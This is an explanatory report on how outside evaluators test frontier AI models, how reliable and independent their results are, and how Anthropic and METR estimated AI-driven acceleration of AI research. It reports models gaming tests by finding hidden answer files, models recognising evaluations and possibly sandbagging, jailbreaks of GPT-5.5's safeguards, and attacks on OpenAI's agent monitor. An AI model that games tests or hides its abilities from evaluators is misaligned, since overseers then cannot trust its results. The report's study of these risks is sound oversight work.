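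Evaluators next turn the threat into tasks. They can't let a model attack a real company, so they give it hacking puzzles or put it in a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for practice attacks. In biology they often use sets of exam questions, and different testers can easily choose the same sets. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that three publicly described sets are the most common in developers' biology tests. One of them, from the nonprofit SecureBio, is so hard that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. If a set's answer key is wrong, or the answers were in the model's training data, the same error will affect every channel that uses the questions. Testers can also share facilities, and OpenAI (2026) reported that faults at one contractor that year affected cyber tests of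 several developers' models.

The evaluators then need a version of the model. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, during training, and outsiders test whichever one they receive. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack. The earlier one finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. If UK AISI had tested only the earlier checkpoint and Anthropic only the later one, they would have seemed to disagree even though both had measured correctly. But with only ten attempts per checkpoint, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time if both checkpoints really succeeded 45% of the time.

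Elicitation can change the result just as much. An evaluator chooses a *harness* (the software that gives the model tools, tracks its work and lets it retry) and a budget of *tokens* (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), UK AISI improved performance on a cyber range by up to 59% by raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million, and performance was still rising at 100 million. Two channels that had both stopped at 10 million would have agreed on a figure that was too low.

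OpenAI advises outside evaluators on getting the most out of its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This makes the outsiders less likely to miss an ability through unfamiliarity with the model. But any weakness in Codex could lower both OpenAI's scores and the outsiders', unless the outsiders also try a harness of their own.

Someone must then decide which attempts succeeded, which is difficult when a model cheats, for instance by finding a hidden answer file. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it is expected to complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task would take a person. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the attempts and disallowed the cheating. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270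 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. If a model solves a task honestly four times in ten, cheats three times and fails three times, its success rate is 40%, 57% or 70%. The effect on a time horizon can be much greater, because a small change in success rates can correspond to a large change in task length. Two evaluators could study the same attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol and publish time horizons more than 20 times apart, so none of the three methods gives a firm measurement. Having AI models grade the attempts would not necessarily help, since AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

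The last step is to infer a risk from the score. Suppose both channels report that a model completes 60% of simulated attacks. The success rate in real attacks could differ, because a real network may have staff watching for intruders and the released model may refuse to help. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure we can learn much from such results beyond the test's specific settings. If both estimates depend on the simulation being realistic, their agreement is no evidence that it is.

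### Checking the developer's work or using different methods

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check the developer's work, from robustness assessments, which apply different methods. The director would get a confirmatory assessment by paying a second laboratory to weigh the drillers' soil samples again, and a robustness assessment by hiring the records team. The first three rows of the table are confirmatory assessments, and the last two are robustness assessments.

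| Assessment | What the outsiders do | What they can catch | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Run the developer's tests again | Software errors; results that depend on small changes in wording or settings | A badly chosen test, which gives the same wrong answer twice |
| Methodology review | Study the design of the tests | Tests of general knowledge that pass for tests of danger; gaps in coverage | Faults that appear only when the tests run |
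| Holistic review | Follow the argument from results to safety claim | Selective evidence; circular reasoning; hidden assumptions | Safeguards that work less well than the documents suggest |
| Open-ended assessment | Choose and run their own tests | Abilities that the developer didn't look for or failed to bring out | Abilities that their own methods or access can't reveal |
| Adversarial testing | Attack the safeguards | Ways round the safeguards | Attacks that nobody on the team thinks of |

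Confirmatory work takes fewer resources to find a specific mistake, especially if outsiders concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. But its evidence comes mainly from the developer. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR also drew on its own time-horizon estimates for several Claude models, which it had not collected for the review. Outsiders who depend on the developer's evidence can still reject the developer's argument, as METR (2026) did when it found that part of a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion.

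A robustness assessment can reveal something the developer never looked for, although few assessments are purely one type. When UK AISI attacked the safeguards on GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. UK AISI's experts found a single method that got the model to answer them, and used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that applied it repeatedly. UK AISI devised the attack itself, so the result was good evidence of a weakness in the safeguards, but it could not have shown whether OpenAI had chosen the right requests. Similarly, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

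If an open-ended assessment contradicts the developer's result, a confirmatory one can help explain why. The outside testers could run the developer's tests in their own harness, then run their own tests in the developer's harness. The director used the same method to trace the gap between her two teams, and here too it misses errors that both sides share.

The Forum also describes outsiders who supplement a developer's staff by designing specialised tests for it. They bring useful knowledge but do not create a second reporting channel. SecureBio helped develop several of the biology tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, according to *SecureBio*, an online summary of its role. It is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. If that chapter relies on the same tests, SecureBio is partly reviewing its own work. It probably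 understands those tests better than anyone else, but a biologist who had no part in them would be more likely to question their design.

### What limited access can hide

Outside testers can miss a dangerous ability because they cannot test the model as thoroughly as its developer can. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

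| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the developer's own tests | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Brief statements about the results | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 (grey-box) | See some of the model's internal workings and train it further on their own data | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | A significant jump in ability |
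| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and alter the internal workings in full | Complete reports and transcripts | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most outside evaluators get only black-box access. If the model's safeguards are on, it may refuse a task it could do, and the evaluator may record the refusal as an inability. Testing a version without safety training avoids much of this problem. Access to the model's written reasoning also helps, because it often shows whether the model tried and failed or decided not to try.

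Rare successes are also easy to miss. Suppose a model can complete an attack in 5% of attempts. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, since 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. With a hundred attempts, the chance falls below 1%. A patient criminal may be able to make a hundred attempts, but many outside evaluators have strict limits on how fast they can send requests. Grey-box access can make up for some of this. If the model gives a dangerous answer to a short question 2% of the time, an evaluator who can see the probabilities it assigns to possible words may be able to find that rate without asking the question dozens of times.

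Other abilities appear only after further training. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may still contain the knowledge to answer them, and a little extra training can bring it out. An evaluator with black-box access can't try this, though an attacker who stole the model could.

Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests because they don't have time to design new ones, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs. They may also lose days to faults that appear only after hours of testing, or because the developer updates the model halfway through and invalidates the earlier results.

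These problems mostly make the outsiders' estimate too low, so a company shouldn't simply average it with its own. If the developer's staff got a model to complete 60% of attacks and the outsiders, with a tenth of the budget, got it to complete 30%, the average of 45% would describe neither setup. The 60% is the better guide to what the model can do, provided somebody has checked the successes for cheating and allowed for luck. By the same reasoning, if the outsiders succeed where the developer failed, the company should believe the outsiders. The director had less reason to prefer the higher tonnage, because her teams could err in either direction.

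Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and one who works for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. They think companies could manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and document rooms on the company's premises.

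Greater access can also reduce independence. The developer's results help outsiders interpret their own, but an evaluator who has read that the model scored 20% may stop testing once she gets 20% too. She can avoid this by recording her own estimate before she reads the developer's report.

### When the model recognises the test

Outside testers who use their own tasks, harness and scoring still test the same model as the developer. If the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, both channels may produce the same wrong answer. *Sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, would make the model look less capable than it is.

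In 2026, Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would hide its abilities if led to understand that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. Apollo found little sign that it did, as the model scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. But there was good evidence that the model often recognised a test of its behaviour, since its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs of this in 52% of the samples and in none of the comparison cases. A model that can recognise tests might behave differently in another one, so GPT-5.5's good results here may not show how it would act if it thought nobody was checking.

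Suppose the developer and an outside evaluator each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their misses are independent, there is a 1% chance that both miss it. If there is also a 5% chance that the model recognises every test and hides the ability, that chance rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Adding a third evaluator of the same quality reduces it only to 5.1%, because a model that recognises every test would hide the ability from all three.

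The company would gain more from an evaluator who can look for signs that a model recognizes a test. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo have been able to read OpenAI models' reasoning where their tests required it. Reading the reasoning reveals recognition only if the model mentions it there, so evaluators with deeper access could also examine the model's internal workings or train it further to see whether hidden abilities appear. Evaluators could instead make tests so similar to ordinary work that the model can't easily distinguish them from real use, though they would have to check that this had worked.

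### Few results that readers can compare

The best way to judge how much outside evaluators add would be to compare their results with the developer's on the same model, but published figures seldom allow this. These tests have few technical standards, so evaluators design and analyse them differently, and companies often omit the details readers need to adjust for the differences. Charnock and colleagues report that in 2025 OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Readers did not learn what those results were, or how large a gap OpenAI would have considered a contradiction. The next section examines a partial exception, in which Anthropic and METR both estimated how much AI speeds up AI research.

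An unexplained twofold difference between a developer's time horizon estimate and METR's could come entirely from how each treats cheating, without either making a mistake. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview and the two GPT models show how large such a gap could be, but they do not measure disagreement between channels because each came from a single evaluator.

A company could make the comparison possible by asking both channels to run a common set of tasks on the same checkpoint, with the same budget and scoring rules. If their results on these tasks differ by more than chance would explain, one of them probably ran the tests incorrectly. If the results match on the common tasks but differ on the channels' separate tasks, the likely cause is the choice of tasks or methods. The common set should be small, because any fault in a shared task affects both channels.

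### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Evaluators can use separate methods and still lack financial or managerial independence. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it model access and tokens for testing. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that support. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators in general as dependent on companies' goodwill.

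Other evaluators have closer ties to the companies they assess. In September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

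Accenture is a large firm, so it may depend less on Anthropic's money than a small nonprofit would. But it could lose other business by publishing an embarrassing report. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a strict audit put the consulting fees at risk too.

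Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence of safety when the company can choose which reports are published. Suppose each evaluator would find 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones reassuring, and evaluators' errors are independent. If a company hires three evaluators and all must publish, three reassuring reports are about 91 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one (0.9³ divided by 0.2³). But if the company hires ten and can suppress any report, it will have at least three reassuring reports to publish almost always for a safe model and 32% of the time for a dangerous one. Three published reassuring reports are then only about three times as likely for a safe model. Readers therefore need to know how many evaluations took place as well as what the published reports found.

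Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar commitment days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

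The companies fear that evaluators' staff could take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious people. These concerns are reasonable, but readers may need the same information to judge a risk. For example, if a model did badly in a cyber test because the developer had limited its computing budget, the size of that budget may be commercially sensitive, but readers need it to interpret the score.

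An outside reviewer can check whether a company's redactions are fair. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them (METR, 2026). In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which describes a later pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it explicitly noted otherwise. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they no longer have to rely only on the company whose model is being assessed.

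Evaluators can also hold back without any formal veto. METR and Redwood Research investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's models in 2026. They planned two days at the company but spent six, and received a more complete set of records only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions about the report.

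### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

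Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Anthropic says it keeps control over new evaluators' reports because those evaluators are still learning how its models work. That could justify letting the company correct factual errors, but not letting it block a report, since it can correct errors by publishing a reply.

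Evaluators inside the company also need its staff to speak freely. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. The companies have discussed having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, which might protect trade secrets but would also discourage anyone from raising a concern. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whichever account is right.

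Embedded evaluators should have more time and information, so they should miss fewer dangers, and they can check how a company reached its decisions. But they may gradually adopt the company's assumptions, as the National Academies warned about software checkers who sit alongside developers. A company that wants a separate estimate of what its model can do could give a second team outside the building the same checkpoint and a comparable budget. It should collect that team's result before the team hears from the company's staff or the embedded evaluators.

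## What happened when Anthropic and METR both estimated how much AI speeds up AI research?

In 2026, Anthropic and METR each estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than in earlier years, and how much of the increase came from using AI in research. Their benchmark estimates were close, at 1.7 and 1.9 times the earlier pace. But METR worked largely from Anthropic's data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would have been.

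### The pace of progress and the threshold

An acceleration factor is the current rate of improvement divided by an earlier rate. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some measure of ability and now gain 20, the factor is 2, and the company makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Some of the extra progress might come from hiring more researchers or buying more chips, so somebody also has to estimate how much came from AI.

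Faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards before the next dangerous ability appears. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, made a similar point in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Acceleration due to AI is more worrying than acceleration due to hiring because better models can help build even better ones, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

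Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic compares that pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

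### A staff survey that proved little

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Much of the evidence was not public, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This evidence included internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

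METR reviewed the argument in May and thought the survey showed little about the overall risk. It wanted a bigger sample, more finely graded answers and different framing, and it had found in earlier research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it.

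METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it had its own evidence, which did not come from Anthropic. Since the model's release, METR's tests had indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them.

### Just below two

By August, Anthropic was estimating acceleration directly. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall factor above 2 plausible.

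METR read the private version of the report and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Even if that estimate were unbiased and had a standard deviation of only 0.2, there would be a 44% chance that the true factor was above 2. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

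METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not, so the two organisations disagreed more about how to describe the estimate than about its size.

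Anthropic gave further estimates in its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with new models. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the speedup at 1.5 or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5. In the card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated it at about 1.7.

### METR's 11 weeks with Anthropic's data

METR carried out a much larger assessment between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, measures of training efficiency, and internal analyses of the speedup. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring acceleration met METR's team often, collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

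METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single measure of ability. METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR could date an unreleased model by when most employees got access to it.

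That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) and Brinsa report results for some other choices.

| METR's estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
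| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR said that most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fitted the data roughly equally well, so the data could not show which was right. Not everyone on METR's team shared its overall judgement, which applied to well-specified tasks and compared October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

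METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved the acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. It was less sure how much of it was due to AI. Its subjective estimate for October 2026 was about 80%, although it thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

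This share affects whether a doubling of the old pace meets the threshold. Suppose the pace is exactly twice what it was, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI speeds up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The company has doubled its historical pace but not the pace it would expect without AI.

### Why being 12 times as productive doesn't mean progressing 12 times as fast

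Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much the most capable internal model sped up their work. Their average estimate in October was about 12 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. It also pointed out that an individual's productivity differs from the company's rate of progress. Suppose a project takes 12 days of coding and 12 days of waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes 13 days instead of 24, which is only about 1.8 times as fast.

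Running more experiments may not speed up research proportionally either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. If they were already testing their best ideas, the extra ones are probably less promising.

Earlier productivity estimates had raised similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used several economic models to convert this into an increase in each researcher's total output. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled output, but only if each line of code was as useful and concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x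 more productive* questioned an earlier claim of fourfold productivity, calling it very unlikely that AI was as valuable as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

METR treated survey evidence consistently. In May it discounted a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk was low, and in the autumn it discounted polls that suggested enormous acceleration.

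### Why METR's figure was higher

The estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 differed because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

These models helped distinguish two explanations for the public results. Anthropic's progress might have jumped once, with its Mythos model, and then returned to the old pace, or it might have stayed faster. Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year and one model brings an extra 5. After six months the company has gained 10 points instead of 5, which looks like a doubling. If progress then returns to normal, the total after a year is 15 points instead of 10, and the apparent acceleration falls to 1.5. The estimate for Anthropic rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added the newer models, which makes a lasting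 change more plausible. That increase is small compared with METR's interval, though, so it does not show that progress was still speeding up.

### What Epoch AI's index could not see

The research group Epoch AI had also published an estimate, based on public models from all companies. It found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. That is a factor of 1.9, the same as METR's, but the two figures do not confirm each other because they compare different periods. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls after the acceleration Epoch AI found.

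Epoch AI's data ended in late 2025, soon after METR's dividing line of October 2025, so it could not show whether progress had accelerated again in 2026. Even an up-to-date index of public models would omit the models Anthropic was using internally, and an index of the best score from any company does not track Anthropic's pace. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of models that reason in writing before they answer. Several curves fitted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

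METR acknowledged that its baseline, Anthropic's progress before late 2025, might have been unusually slow. For example, if Anthropic gained 10 points a year in that period when 13 would have been normal, a later rate of 19 points would be 1.9 times its own past rate but only about 1.5 times the normal one. Some of the acceleration would then be catching up. This could partly explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, although the lack of those companies' unreleased models could also have lowered it.

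### Mostly the same data

Anthropic's estimate of 1.7 and METR's estimate of 1.9 were based on mostly the same evidence, so they are not fully independent. Both relied on Anthropic's benchmark index, its internal test results and the work of its staff. METR had also seen Anthropic's analyses before it reached its own conclusion.

If the index overstated the recent rate of progress by a quarter, the true factors would be about 1.4 and 1.5 instead of 1.7 and 1.9. The two estimates would still agree closely, but both would be too high. This could happen if models were improving fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement.

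Naam makes a stronger version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI does much worse on messy real tasks than benchmark-based forecasts suggest, and that the gap is growing. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not released comparable figures. His argument is a good reason to doubt that benchmark progress carries over to research in general, but it does not show that Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than METR estimated.

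METR's judgement was still useful. METR chose its own methods, tested assumptions that could have made the acceleration almost disappear, and looked for other explanations, such as compute. It also compared Anthropic's private and public statements, which no outside reader could do. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was probably not just looking for support for what it already believed. The assessment was mainly confirmatory, and it gives readers more reason to trust the calculation than the benchmarks behind it.

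METR's own tests come closer to a second measurement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents evidence from METR's evaluations of public models. These tests reduce reliance on Anthropic's scores but leave out the unreleased models that raised the October estimate. According to the post's title, the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

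### Evidence that readers could not check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether a conclusion depended on it.

Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but they have to take much of the rest on trust. For example, METR reported that it had seen no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. METR was not confident in the conclusion because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detail. It said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

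Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that revealing what drove the speedup would help others go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding research methods, but it is less convincing for hiding broad forecasts of acceleration, from which a rival would learn little about how to achieve it.

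Somebody else could check the evidence without publishing it. Thezvi suggests that Congress ask for the full report and subpoena it if necessary. A second reviewer with the same access as METR could also check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence, but not whether Anthropic's records are accurate.

### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Within days of METR's reports, Anthropic changed its public position in the registration statement for its first public sale of shares, which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and then amended. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Zinner compares the versions and quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

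| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed an acceleration in this way before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
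| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model, which Anthropic said did not seem close to replacing its research staff, while the filing concerns the pace of progress across models. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

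A threshold based on expectations makes sense when measurements are this uncertain. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the benchmarks could not show whether the pace had already doubled. If Anthropic waited until the whole interval was above 2, it might act long after the doubling. As it acknowledged in the filing, much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators, because a model's scores reflect research that its developers have already done.

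But outsiders can't easily check an expectation. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but the redactions kept it from discussing them.

METR's reports appeared on 5 November, but the order of events does not show that they caused the decision. Three days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and it had its own forecasts. METR's questions and early findings could have influenced Anthropic's staff during their 11 weeks of work together, but Anthropic did not cite METR's assessment as its reason. The decision is also poor evidence that METR's estimate was right, because Anthropic based the decision on future models and on much of the same internal data.

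Anthropic said it was still assessing that data and working out what meeting the threshold implied. Under its policy, it plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

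McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", including where it stood relative to its policy. To make the analysis comparable with METR's, Anthropic would have to state which models it included, which earlier period it used as a baseline and how it separated the effect of AI from that of hiring. It could also test the trend on research tasks not used in the index, and let an outside group choose and score them.
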